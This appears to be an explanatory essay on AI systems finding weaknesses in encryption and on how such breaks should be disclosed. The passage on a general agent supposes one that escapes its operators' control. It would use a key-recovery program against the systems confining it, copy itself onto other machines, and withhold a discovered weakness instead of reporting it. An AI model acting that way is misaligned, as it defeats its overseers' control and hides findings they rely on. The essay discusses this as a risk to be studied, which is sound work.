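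Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because cryptographers are still choosing new standards and can discard weak candidates (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that encryption relies on.

### From a broken cipher to a takeover

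A mathematical weakness can do damage only if somebody turns it into a working program, chooses targets and gains access to their data or networks. With a narrow prover, people must do all of this, though they need not be the prover's owners. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have proved hackable, so any code-breaking methods they discover may be at risk.

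Computers use digital signatures to check that an update comes from its maker, so someone who could forge a widely used signature could install malicious software on many machines. A break in encryption would also expose data collected earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and repairing the encryption would not protect the data they already have. Some equipment is also hard or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

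A government that used such a method to secretly read its opponents' messages for years might become very hard to remove. That would be a takeover by people rather than by AI, but it deserves as much concern as many AI accidents. The danger is limited because different encryption schemes depend on different mathematical problems, and people can disconnect important machines while they replace a broken scheme.

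A general agent with the same mathematical ability is more dangerous because it would not need a human accomplice. The agents that attacked HAWK also wrote and tested a complete program for recovering keys, although Anthropic had asked them to and they used test keys. An agent trying to escape its operators' control could use such a program against the systems that confine it or to take over more computers, as in Carlsmith's example of a system that hacks computers and copies itself. It could also find a weakness and not report it, much as the sealed prover in Yudkowsky's thought experiment could withhold a proof.

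Breaking a cipher would still not amount to a takeover, because the agent would also have to keep its power once people began shutting machines down. The mathematics would add to the danger by making passwords easier to steal and updates easier to forge, but the agent would need other abilities to take over.

### Publishing and withholding dangerous results

A company that finds a weakness can publish it, keep it secret or tell a few people first. Publishing it lets others check the claim and protect themselves, but also helps attackers. After PHP's developers released emergency fixes for the October flaws, attempts to exploit the flaws surged and some organisations took their websites offline.

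Most software flaws can be fixed within days or weeks, so a short delay before publication usually does little harm, but replacing a form of encryption takes years. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the most important US federal systems have until the end of 2030 to replace their key exchange methods and until the end of 2031 to replace their signature methods, with the remaining systems to follow by 2035. If a practical attack on current encryption appeared tomorrow, publishing it in full would leave many users exposed for much of that time.

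Secrecy may not last that long, however. Two companies say they reached the same disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and each independently found weaknesses in current cryptography. A third laboratory could well repeat the discovery and might not tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses and replace the affected schemes quickly, but a much weaker reason to publish a working method before the replacement is ready.

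The Free Press Journal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop putting cryptography questions to the company's models because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI has not confirmed the message. Restricting the work to a small team lowers the risk of a leak but makes it more likely that someone else will find a weakness first.

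Partial secrecy also causes problems. In late November, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption behind banks and cryptocurrencies. An Anthropic employee's link to the review group's new website drew 1.9 million views within hours, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The lattice papers turned out to pose no practical threat. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public.

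Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants laboratories to report failed attacks as well as successful ones and to give academic cryptographers access to their best models. Failed attacks are useful evidence about which schemes to trust, and reporting them reveals much less than reporting a working method would. These reports would also make the companies' silence easier to interpret.

Companies can sometimes prove that they have an attack without revealing how it works. If a company claimed to have a practical way to factor large numbers, reviewers could choose a number and ask for its factors, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying them. This would not work for an attack that still takes too much computation to run, so reviewers would have to read the argument in confidence or check an unpublished formal proof of it.

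The best policy for publishing a result probably depends on whether it works at the sizes people use. A theorem like the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis harms no one immediately, and mathematicians can learn from it, so its discoverers should publish it at once. If an attack threatens systems in use, the discoverers should promptly say which schemes to replace, but share the method only with a small group of reviewers until most users have switched. OpenAI and Anthropic have done only part of this. They told the US government and urged everyone to adopt the new standards, but did not say in their statement which schemes are weak or by how much.

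The choice of reviewers matters too. The NSA protects American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, and secret weaknesses help it do that. Other countries have to decide how quickly to replace their encryption based on what they are told by two companies and a government with an interest in reading their messages. Independent cryptographers from several countries would give them a more reliable basis for that decision if they had access to the full results and permission to publish their own estimate of the danger.
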